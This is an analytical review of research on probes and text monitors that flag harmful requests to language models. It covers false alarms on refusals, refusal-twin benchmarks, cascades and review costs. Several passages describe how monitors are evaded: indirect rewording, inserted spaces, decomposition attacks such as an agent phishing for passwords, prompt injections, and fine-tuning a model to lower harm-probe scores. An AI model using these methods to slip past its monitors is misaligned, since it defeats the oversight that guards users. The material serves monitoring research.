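In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether a probe could detect harmful intent when the subject was held fixed. The test used 163 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request in innocuous wording and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. The probe was a difference of means, built with Llorente-Saguer's method from ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new prompts from such collections, but 0.590, 0.605 and 0.690 on the pairs.

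The scores did respond to intent. Within a pair, the harmful request got the higher score 66%, 72% and 85% of the time in the three models. The AUROCs are lower because they also compare harmful requests with harmless prompts about other topics. The invented scores below show an extreme case.

| Topic | Harmless twin | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | 1 | 2 |
| Locks | 4 | 5 |
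| Explosives | 7 | 8 |

Here the probe orders every pair correctly. Harmful intent adds 1 to the score, but moving from cleaning products to explosives adds 6. The harmful request scores higher than the harmless prompt in six of the nine possible comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags the harmless questions about locks and explosives. Ordering pairs correctly does not help a monitor much, because it has to apply one threshold to every request, without a twin for comparison. In Schwarz's data, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests also flagged between 78% and 92% of the harmless twins.

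These results are unlikely to reflect a plan to refuse, because two of the three models were abliterated, meaning modified to suppress refusals. The prompts in each pair also differed in how harmful they were. On a subset of 70 pairs, Schwarz had the models answer both prompts and checked whether the replies gave real help towards a harmful aim. Depending on the model, 26% to 61% of the replies to harmful requests did, compared with at most 1.4% of the replies to their twins.

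A later version of *The Entanglement Wall* increases the manually reviewed pairs to 450 and similarly finds that the main probes caught most of the harmful requests but also blocked most of the harmless ones on the same topics. An automated judge agreed that the two prompts shared a topic in 93% of pairs but were framed alike in only 72%, so the pairs are matched less closely on wording than on subject.

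Other ways of scoring the same kind of activations did far better. Two methods that account for how activations spread around their averages had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97 on 70 of the pairs, without having trained on any pairs. Schwarz had also changed the reference data and the way of combining tokens, so the improvement is not due to the scoring method alone. Both methods still produced false alarms, and methods of this type blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless requests. They caught fewer of the harmful requests in other sets of pairs. The activations evidently contain information about intent that a plain difference of means does not separate from the topic.

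Even the spacing of the text can affect a probe's score. When Schwarz inserted spaces or underscores into the requests, the AUROC of the probe on Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.82 to 0.73 with spaces and 0.72 with underscores. The changes barely affected the model itself, which was still right about 98% of the time when choosing directly between the two requests in a pair. Truncation may explain part of the drop, because the probe used only the first 64 tokens and the altered requests were longer than that.

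*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that looks for consistent evidence across several segments of an exchange rather than an isolated cue. As Schwarz notes, this reduced false alarms, but the detector still did worse on professional conversations full of specialist terms.

### When probes beat word counts

In some tests, probes appear to do more than count keywords. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) mainly tests whether a probe still works after further training has changed the model. The study also compared probes with classifiers given only the text, and it used XSTest for both training and testing.

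XSTest suits this comparison because the same alarming words occur in its safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts that shared alarming words together, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. If "kill" appeared in the test group, it appeared in both safe and unsafe prompts, so a rule that "kill" means harm could not separate them.

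Probes on four base models had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had 0.728. The probes scored higher in all eight groups for all four models, so they were detecting more than alarming words.

Tsatsos then ran the probes on prompts from other sources. These were 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 toxic prompts, both from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The range in each row covers the four base models.

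| Prompts | Share that the probes flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic (OR-Bench) | 59–81% |
| Benign but harmful-sounding (OR-Bench) | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0–3% |

A developer who tested only on ordinary instructions would have concluded that false alarms were rare. On the OR-Bench prompts, the probes' AUROCs dropped to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and the probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03. The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so a stricter reviewer might have flagged some of the "benign" prompts. The score scale also shifted. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

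The text classifier in this study was also a fairly weak baseline. It had little information about the meaning of words that were new in the held-out group, while the language model had learned from vast amounts of text how those words relate to others. Sentence embeddings provide some of that knowledge without the large model, and they matched linear probes at the instruction token in the tests by Mishra and colleagues. On the reworded prompts, both had AUROCs of about 0.8, against 0.75 for word counts. Much of the advantage of probes over word counts may therefore come from general knowledge of language rather than anything specific to harm.

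### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement between reported scores comes from differences in the test sets. Llorente-Saguer reported AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.988 for two small models on harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources. Schwarz, using one of the same recipes, got 0.59 to 0.69 when the two classes shared their topics, because subject matter then gave the probe less help in separating them. Some overlap between the classes remained even in Llorente-Saguer's tests, where recall was between 65% and 86% at a 1% false-positive rate.

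The probe's position explains less of its score than subject matter and wording do. Wang and colleagues tried the first, a middle and the last layer, and the probes failed on AdvBench at all three. The choice of token can matter a lot, but no one position is consistently better. In Fomin's experiments, moving from the last token of the user's message to the final token before the reply raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but cut it on a collection of malicious emails from 71% to 29%. A gain at the later token is also ambiguous, because the model's plan to refuse is readable there and the probe may be detecting that plan rather than harmful content.

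The training labels matter more, and their variety seems to matter at least as much as their number. Tsatsos beat the text classifiers on XSTest with only 450 training prompts, because those prompts included harmless uses of alarming words. Wang and colleagues used ordinary prompts as their harmless training examples, and their probes flagged up to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Mishra and colleagues varied the number of labels, using training sets that included both harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful requests that are not obviously so. Going from 100 to 2,000 examples per class raised Latent Guard's AUROC at the instruction token only from 0.63 to 0.65 on the reworded prompts. Like the difference of means in the toy example, Latent Guard cannot reduce the weight of a misleading property. A linear probe fitted by logistic regression can, and with 2,000 examples per class it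 no longer lost accuracy when a persuasive argument surrounded the harmful request. On those prompts it beat the embedding classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, with a clear lead in all 15 models.

The larger training sets also made probes less sensitive to alarming vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues took 236 everyday instructions and changed one or two words in each to sound violent or criminal. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many of these as the model refused. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, while an embedding classifier with the same training data gained only 3. But at that same threshold, the linear probe at the instruction token flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused about 4% of them. This probe had largely stopped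 reacting to violent words, but its false alarms had moved to harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

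## Why alarms go off when the model refuses correctly

A correct refusal contains most of what a harm probe responds to, except the harmful help itself. The subject is dangerous, the wording is often alarming, and the model's activations usually encode the danger. If a probe's training didn't teach it to distinguish replies that help from replies that decline, it can score the two equally.

### How a refusal comes to score high

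Suppose a user asks how to make the poison ricin and the model replies, "I can't help with making ricin, because it could kill someone." A probe that covers the whole exchange scores the request's tokens first, and their activations don't depend on what the model writes next. If the monitor uses the highest token score, a high score on the request triggers the alarm before the refusal begins.

A probe limited to the reply still receives information about the request, because attention carries information from earlier tokens forward as the model writes. A sensible refusal depends on that information. Without it, the model couldn't name ricin and would have no reason to decline.

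The refusal also adds dangerous words, because a polite refusal usually mentions what the model won't do and often explains the harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example of such a word in a harmless reply. The team fine-tuned an abliterated Llama 3 8B to lower the scores that harm probes gave to its replies, updating the probes after each step. The resulting model rarely refused harmful requests openly, and it answered one with a dessert recipe. A new linear probe, applied to each token of the recipe, gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

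The training labels probably explain this. The team fitted its probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions and gave every token the label of its completion. In a harmful text about explosives, "the" and "bomb" are both labelled harmful, but "the" is just as common in harmless texts, so only "bomb" helps a probe distinguish the two. The paper presents the result as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable after fine-tuning. For a monitor of harmful replies, the same score is a false alarm on a single token. Averaging over the recipe would dilute it, but it would keep its full effect if the monitor took the maximum, the kind of rule that worked best for Kramár and colleagues on long prompts.

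The model's judgement that a request is harmful raises the score further, even if the probe doesn't detect the plan to refuse. That plan depends on the judgement, so the judgement signal is probably strong when the model refuses correctly. A jailbreak that makes a request look harmless to the model weakens this signal, so a probe that detects it can score a safe refusal higher than a successful attack.

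### An example with two features

A toy example, in which two numbers describe each exchange, shows how much a probe's behavior depends on its training examples. T is 1 if the subject is dangerous and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the model gives any assistance and 0 if it declines. The developer wants to detect harmful replies, so the only positive case is T = 1 and C = 1.

Suppose first that the training set contains no refusals. Its positive examples are all (1, 1) and its negative examples are all (0, 1). The difference of means is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which gives C no weight. With the threshold halfway between the means, the probe raises an alarm when T > 0.5. It makes no errors on its training set, but it also raises an alarm on a refused harmful request, (1, 0).

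Suppose T is 1 when a request is harmful, C is 1 when the model answers it, and each is 0 otherwise. Once the training set includes refusals as negative examples, T alone no longer works, because it is the same for answered and refused harmful requests. C alone also fails, because it is 1 for every answered request, including harmless ones. The rule T + C > 1.5 classifies all four cases correctly, because it is met only when the model answers a harmful request.

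| Exchange | T | C | Trained without refusals: T − 0.5 | Trained with refusals: T + C − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (alarm) | 0.5 (alarm) |
| Harmless request, answered | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful request, refused | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (alarm) | −0.5 |
| Harmless request, refused | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Including a few refusals among the negative examples may not be enough to prevent these false alarms, depending on how the developer fits the weights. With nine harmless answers for every refused harmful request, the average negative example is (0.1, 0.9), and the difference of means becomes (0.9, 0.1). An answered harmful request then scores 1.0 and a refused one 0.9. Both are above the halfway threshold of 0.59, so the refusal still sets off the alarm. Logistic regression with a very small penalty on large weights ends up close to T + C > 1.5 whatever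 the ratio of harmless answers to refusals, because the examples nearest the boundary determine its result.

Labelled refusals are less help to a probe that reads only the prompt, since it can at best predict C.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether activations reveal a harmful action before the model takes it. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening of an unsafe response and trained probes on the last token of that opening. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings.

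In the toy example's terms, T was almost perfectly readable, but the future value of C was not. A second test, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, used a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of the model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000. The score along that direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued with an unsafe response. Fomin and colleagues describe these as negative results of limited scope, and other probes might predict better. But a probe that reads only the prompt and detects mainly its subject will flag many requests that the model then refuses.

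### Which target makes the alarm false

A developer may want to detect misuse attempts (requests for harmful help), harmful output (replies that provide such help), or safeguard failures (wrong decisions by the model about whether to help). The table shows whether an alarm would be correct under each target.

| Exchange | Target: misuse attempts | Target: harmful output | Target: safeguard failure |
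|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | correct | false | false |
| Harmful request, compliance | correct | correct | correct |
| Harmless request, compliance | false | false | false |
| Harmless request, refusal | false | false | correct |

The targets give different labels only to refusals, so a test set without refusals can't show which target a monitor detects. A probe meant to detect harmful output might do very well on such a test set while actually detecting misuse attempts. The mistake would become apparent only in use, when the probe flagged requests that the model had declined.

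The table omits another case in which harmful output and safeguard failure don't coincide. If a model agrees to explain how to make ricin but gets the chemistry wrong, its safeguards have failed even though it has produced little harmful output. Some developers count only wrongful compliance as a safeguard failure, and by that definition the alarm in the bottom right cell is also false.

Which of the three targets to monitor depends on the purpose. A team looking for accounts that repeatedly seek weapons advice needs to know about refused requests, since a determined user may rephrase a request until the model answers it. Software that cuts off harmful replies doesn't need an alarm when the model refuses.

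Anthropic's self-assessment system records whether a request is potentially harmful separately from whether Claude refused it, instead of combining the two in one score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then fills in fields for whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also writes a one-sentence explanation.

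If the request and the refusal are recorded in separate fields, a developer can identify any row of the table. A request marked "harmful" and "refused" is a blocked attempt, one marked "harmful" and "not refused" may have led to a harmful output, and one marked "harmless" and "refused" suggests an over-refusal. A single probe score can't separate these cases, because a refused request and an answered one could produce the same high value. The developer would also need a second probe for the refusal or a check of the reply's text.

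In self-assessment, the model writes its verdict as text, so this isn't an activation probe. Like a probe, though, it saves some computation, because it reuses the model's stored computations for the conversation and needs only an added instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier about harm, not the accuracy of the refusal field. The assessment also comes after the response, too late to stop it.

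### Refusal twins

We can directly test whether a monitor responds to the model's actions or to the subject of the conversation by giving it two conversations that are identical until the model complies in one and refuses in the other. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built such pairs in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and call the refusing copies "refusal twins". Their monitors are language models that read the text of a conversation rather than the model's activations, so the results are evidence about monitoring in general but do not measure how probes perform.

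The conversations are decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps for an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. Pramod and colleagues mark two points in each attack. The first harmful step is where the agent first commits to anything harmful, and the final step is where it commits to the user's overall goal. In one attack, the agent drafts a phishing message and later commits to sending it at message 25, the first harmful step. It collects the passwords that come back and commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker at message 67, the final step.

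One monitor, built on Google's open model Gemma 4 26B, read the whole conversation so far and rated the agent's latest action from 1 to 10. At the final step, it scored compliance above the matching refusal in 561 of 582 pairs and gave both the same score in the other 21. But with a threshold that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, it flagged 79% of the paired conversations in which the agent refused.

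Both results can be true because the ranking compares two messages at the same position, while the flag rate counts an alarm anywhere in the conversation. This monitor gave the refusals themselves an average score close to 1 and never flagged them. Its alarms came earlier, in the text that each twin shares with the attack.

Some of those alarms were justified, because an agent that refuses only at the final step of the phishing attack has already sent the email and collected the passwords. To separate such cases, Pramod and colleagues made more sets of 548 twins with the refusal at different points. The table gives the results for two Gemma monitors, the action monitor described above and an intent monitor, which read the same conversations but judged the intent behind all the tasks so far.

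| Monitor | Agent refuses at | Twins flagged | First alarm before any harmful step | First alarm between the first harmful step and the refusal | First alarm on the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | first harmful step | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Action | final step | 83% | 47% | 36% | 0% |
| Intent | first harmful step | 96% | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| Intent | final step | 97% | 88% | 5% | 4% |

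The action monitor raised an alarm in 83% of the cases where the agent refused at the final step. In 36% of these cases, the alarm came after the agent had begun to do harm. If the target is harmful action, those alarms are correct, and the figure of 79% overstates the problem. The alarms in the remaining 47% of cases are still false, and that rate is far above the 10% that the threshold allowed on ordinary conversations.

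Even these early alarms usually had some basis. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms from three monitors and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message the agent had not yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis in the conversation. Language models labeled the first harmful step, so its exact position is open to dispute.

The intent monitor had a different fault. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor gave the refusal an average score of 9.3 out of 10, and 94% of these refusals reached its alarm threshold. (Few of them appear in the last column of the table because an earlier message had usually set off the alarm.) A typical refusal explains that the sequence of tasks looks like fraud. Because the monitor has to judge the user's intent, this explanation counts as further evidence against the user.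 The high score is correct if the monitor is meant to detect misuse attempts.

The effect of naming the danger is clearer in a third monitor, which uses one call to the language model to quote suspicious passages and another to score the quotations. On Gemma, it gave refusals an average score of 5.1 at the first harmful step and 7.5 at the final step, because the first call had quoted the concern stated in the refusal. Both averages were below the monitor's threshold of 9.1. The action monitor gave the same refusals scores of about 1, so asking clearly what the agent is doing can largely cancel the effect of alarming words.

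These results were not limited to Gemma as a monitor. The intent monitor scored refusals between 8.0 and 9.3 on nine of the ten models that ran it. Two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, scored the refusals as safe but still flagged 30% to 36% of the twins that refused at the first harmful step. However, Gemma wrote all the refusals, and refusals in another model's style might score differently.

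The benchmark also includes prompt injections, where a malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the harmless versions, the agent ignores the instruction and finishes its user's task, which is a kind of correct refusal. The intent monitor did little better than chance on these tests (AUROC 0.521) and gave 63% of the harmless conversations the maximum score. The action monitor reached an AUROC of 0.985 and caught 99.7% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

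The action monitor did so much better on injections partly because everything before the malicious instruction was innocent, so an agent that ignored the instruction had done nothing suspicious. Pramod and colleagues also set the threshold for injections on conversations with refusals, but the threshold for decomposition attacks on ordinary conversations. A different threshold could not have removed all the errors on decomposition attacks, because the action monitor's AUROC for distinguishing attacks from twins that refused at the first harmful step was only 0.83.

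Like these text monitors, an activation probe gives an attack and its refusal twin identical scores up to the point where they differ, so any alarm before that point goes off in both conversations. Results from the text monitors can't show how strongly a probe would respond to the refusal itself.

### Hazard features during a refusal

Direct evidence about activations during refusals is weaker. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) examined SAE features while the small model Gemma 2 2B answered or refused biology questions. The study averaged the features over the tokens of each reply and sorted them into five groups, including hazard features and refusal features. On 39% of the hazardous prompts, the model refused while hazard features were active, and on 82% of the benign prompts, it answered while refusal features were active.

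Each of three categories had 100 prompts. I assume that each count in the table below covers only the kind of reply named in its column, as DeLeeuw's labels imply.

| Prompts | Refusals | Refusals with active hazard features | Answers | Answers with active refusal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign biology | 16 | 5 | 84 | 82 |
| Dual-use biology | 24 | 19 | 76 | 76 |
| Close to hazardous | 67 | 39 | 33 | 33 |

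On that reading, the "refusal" features were active in 191 of 193 answers, so their activity is almost useless for telling whether the model is refusing. DeLeeuw suggests that they may respond to biology in general. The hazard features don't closely match how dangerous the prompt is either. They were active in 58% of refusals to hazardous prompts and 79% of refusals to dual-use ones, although 24 refusals is a small sample.

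DeLeeuw's method of choosing features makes such results likely. DeLeeuw added a feature to the catalogue if its activity differed strongly between more and less hazardous prompts, without checking whether its meaning fitted the category. Later inspection showed that many of the top features respond to general technical or governance vocabulary. Probes trained on mismatched datasets have the same weakness.

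DeLeeuw also combines the features into a divergence score,

D = 1 − cos(f, Ms)

where s is a list of five numbers describing the visible reply (refusal, answer, hedge and so on) and f gives the strengths of the five feature groups. M is a matrix that translates the description of a reply into the feature strengths one would expect with it. D is near 0 when the expected and actual features match and grows as they diverge. In the main experiment on Gemma 2, DeLeeuw fitted M on the same 75 prompts used for evaluation, and hazardous prompts had higher average scores than benign ones. Calibrating on differently framed prompts reversed that order.

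A second result, from Gemma 4 E2B, is poor evidence that the features distinguish answers from refusals. D averaged 0.896 for answers and 0.249 for refusals, with no overlap, but the label of the reply is itself an input to D. Within each group the scores hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004. The formula would have produced two tight clusters even if f had been exactly the same for every prompt.

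DeLeeuw calls a refusal shallow if hazard features stay active during it and D is high. On this view, the refusal masks a dangerous tendency without suppressing it, and reframing the request might be enough to elicit the harmful answer. A simpler explanation is that the model is representing the subject it has declined to help with. A model that refuses to explain how to spread anthrax has to process "anthrax" and "spread", and it may repeat both words in its reply. Features for these subjects would be active whether the refusal is robust or fragile.

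Other evidence favours the simpler explanation. Llorente-Saguer's probes worked about equally well on abliterated models, so a readable harm signal can't by itself show how firmly a model refuses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports a readable harm signal in fine-tuned models whose safe behaviour was hard to remove by abliteration. Abliteration changed these models' harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. New linear probes on the fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

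That comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned models mostly evaded harmful requests instead of refusing them, and the team measured the AUROCs on stored examples, not on the models' own refusals. Some refusals may still be shallow in DeLeeuw's sense. A researcher could test this by sorting a model's refusals by the strength of their hazard features, rewording the requests, and checking whether the model complies more often where those features were stronger.

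## What false alarms cost at a fixed review budget

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It refuses 900 of the harmful ones and answers the other 100. A monitor scores every request. Its false-positive rate is 1%, and its recall is 0.9 on the harmful requests that the model refuses and 0.2 on those it answers. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two recalls resembles what researchers have measured.

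| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Harmful, refused | 900 | 90% | 810 |
| Harmful, answered | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,820 |

The monitor catches 830 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so its recall on a benchmark with this mixture would be 83%. But only 20 of its 10,820 alarms, about one in 540, are for requests that the model would have answered harmfully, and it misses the other 80 such requests.

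Most of the alarms are false because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Even a monitor that caught every harmful request would raise 9,990 false alarms alongside 1,000 true ones. Raising recall on refused requests from 0.9 to 1 would add 90 alarms without preventing any harmful answers.

### Blocking, review and account action

If software blocks every flagged request, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stops. The 810 blocks on requests the model would have refused anyway make little difference.

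Companies often respond to flagged requests with something milder than blocking. OpenAI delays some requests for extra safety checks unless the user retries on a faster, possibly weaker model, and in Codex it can reroute a flagged request to another model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says this sometimes happens to legitimate users, who then see a notice. A milder response makes each false alarm less disruptive but doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

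Human review is slower, and at three minutes per alarm, reviewing all 10,820 would take 541 hours, or 27 hours for each of the 20 that matter. A team with time for only 1,000 alarms would find about two of the 20 if it picked at random. It could find fewer by starting with the highest scores, because refused requests tend to score higher than answered ones.

Reviewers also have little reason to trust such a monitor. A reviewer looking for harmful answers could dismiss every alarm unread and be right 99.8% of the time. If the monotony makes reviewers miss half of the harmful answers, the team finds 10 instead of 20 in about the same time.

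When accounts are suspended because of flagged requests, the risk to innocent users grows with the number of requests they send. Suppose 9,990 innocent users send 100 harmless requests each, and each request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that a user gets at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so suspending accounts after a single alarm would affect about 6,300 innocent users.

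In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security researchers, so they are not independent. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it sometimes flags legitimate defensive work. Some users see a message that their conversations have "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological risk.

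Public figures on account bans don't show how many result from false alarms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The overturned bans were about 11% of the appeals but 0.4% of the bans. Most banned users probably never appealed, and the total includes bans for all causes, such as creating an account in an unsupported country.

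### Passing alarms to a stronger classifier

In a cascade, a probe screens all the traffic and passes only some cases to a stronger classifier. Kramár and colleagues trace this approach to a 2001 object detector whose first layer quickly rejected most negative examples.

A false alarm from the probe now triggers only a second check, so the developer can set a much lower threshold. Suppose lowering it raises the false-positive rate in the opening example to 10%, recall on refused harmful requests to 0.97 and recall on answered ones to 0.7. The second classifier then confirms 1% of the harmless requests it receives, 90% of the refused harmful ones and 60% of the answered harmful ones.

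| Requests | Passed on by the probe | Confirmed by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Harmful, refused | 873 | 786 |
| Harmful, answered | 70 | 42 |
| Total | 100,843 | 1,827 |

The number of alarms sent to reviewers falls from 10,820 to 1,827, while the number that concern harmful answers rises from 20 to 42. This requires running the second classifier on a tenth of the traffic.

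The result depends heavily on how the second classifier handles harmless requests that the probe wrongly flagged. These are harder to classify than ordinary requests, so a classifier that flags 1% of ordinary traffic might flag 10% of them, which would bring false alarms back to the original 9,990. If it also detected only 20% of the answered harmful requests that reached it, the cascade would find 14, fewer than the probe alone finds at its stricter threshold.

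In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 flags. The team did not report how many flags were correct, but false alarms could be at most 0.05% of traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

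The final score in this system is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's, so the classifier needs a strong opposing score to cancel a confident false alarm from the probe. If the final threshold were zero, for example, a probe score of 4 would still lead to a flag unless the classifier's score fell below about −4.9.

McKenzie and colleagues instead take the cases with probe scores closest to the median, send them to a language model, and average the two predictions. This works well if most of the probe's false alarms score near the median, but a false alarm with a score far above it gets no second check. A probe that has learned to react to alarming words will produce some of these high-scoring false alarms.

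### Recall on the requests that the model answers

The opening example assumed that monitors catch refused requests far more often than answered ones. The evidence comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). The study took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a language model to write each at three levels of explicitness. In one example, the blunt version demands a foolproof plan to rob an old lady, while the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour.

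Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats and kept it fixed. The table shows results for the indirect requests, of which the model refused 307.

| Monitor | Reads | AUROC | Recall on refused | Recall on answered |
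|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | activations | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Attention probe | activations | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| WildGuard | text | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The linear probe flagged 94% of blunt requests, but when the same requests were indirect, it caught only about one in five of those that the model answered. A developer who tested it only on blunt requests would have seen only the first figure. Text guards can also miss indirect requests, so the second classifier in the cascade example, which confirms 60% of answered requests, would be a fairly good one.

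Karne's checks make it unlikely that the indirect requests ask for something milder that the model is right to answer. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 and judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer, judged against the original request.

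The refused requests might simply be more harmful than the answered ones. Karne split the text guards' results by type of harm, and the guards' combined recall was higher on refused requests in all eight categories. A difference in subject is therefore an unlikely explanation, although severity could still vary within a category. "Answered" is also defined loosely, since it includes requests that the model refused seven times out of eight.

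### The model's own harm reading

The activation monitors' low recall is explained fairly directly by how far each request lay along a harm direction at the instruction token. Karne computed this direction as a difference of means and measured each request's position along it in units of the standard deviation across the 10,000 harmless chats.

| Wording | Average reading, refused requests | Average reading, answered requests |
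|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 3.06 | 1.22 |
| Direct | 3.86 | 1.54 |
| Blunt | 4.90 | 1.52 |

A threshold of 2.11 flags 1% of harmless chats. On average, refused requests score well above it and answered requests score below it, regardless of wording, though the average for blunt answered requests is based on only 12 cases. Among indirect requests, 66% of the refused ones and 24% of the answered ones exceed the threshold. These percentages are also Latent Guard's recalls, because Latent Guard uses the same reading as its score.

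Softer wording seems to lower the reading. For the 344 requests that switched from refused to answered, it fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softest one the model answered. The reading along the refusal direction also fell. When the model misjudges a request, a probe that detects the model's judgement can therefore fail on it too, even if the probe doesn't detect any plan to refuse. These measurements are correlations, though a steering test on Qwen3Guard also suggests that bluntness alone can look like harm.

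Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed requests but causes more false alarms. The linear probe missed 338 of the 344 switched requests at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 270 at 1%, and 107 at 10%. A review team that raised the threshold to the 0.1% level to cut its workload would lose almost all of the alarms it most needs.

### Why stacking monitors helps so little

Developers often hope one monitor will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting an alarm from either monitor as an alarm from the pair. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 switched requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor.

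But a second monitor also adds false alarms. That pair flagged 1.8% of harmless chats, and loosening the best single monitor's threshold to reach the same rate reduced its misses to 116. To keep the pair's false alarm rate within 1%, each monitor needs a stricter threshold and catches fewer harmful requests on its own. Under that budget, no pair beat the best single monitor, and combining all seven in this way left 184 misses. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors also missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

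Averaging scores works better than Karne's summary suggests. Only one averaged pair beat the best single monitor, with 133 misses, but many pairs missed fewer requests than either member did alone. The linear probe missed 270 requests and the attention probe missed 259, while their average missed 232. Qwen3Guard missed 245 alone and 225 when averaged with the linear probe. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging a probe with a small text classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. Their probe and classifier also ranked attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. A developer who already has one very good monitor may gain nothing from adding a weaker one, but averaging two mediocre monitors can catch more requests than using either alone.

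### Using the refusal as a rival detector

A model's refusals are a harm detector that needs no extra computation, and refusing a harmless request counts as a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues therefore asked whether a monitor catches more harmful prompts than the model's refusals do when both make the same number of false alarms.

The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, reworded so that many harmful prompts looked innocent and many harmless ones looked harmful. The median model of the 15 tested refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught.

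| Detector | Median share of harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's refusals | 0.32 |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 0.23 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 0.44 |
| Linear probe, instruction token, 2,000 examples per class | 0.32 |
| Word counts, same training examples | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.40 |

At the instruction token, Latent Guard did clearly worse than the refusals in 13 models and clearly better in none. At the template token, it did clearly better in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

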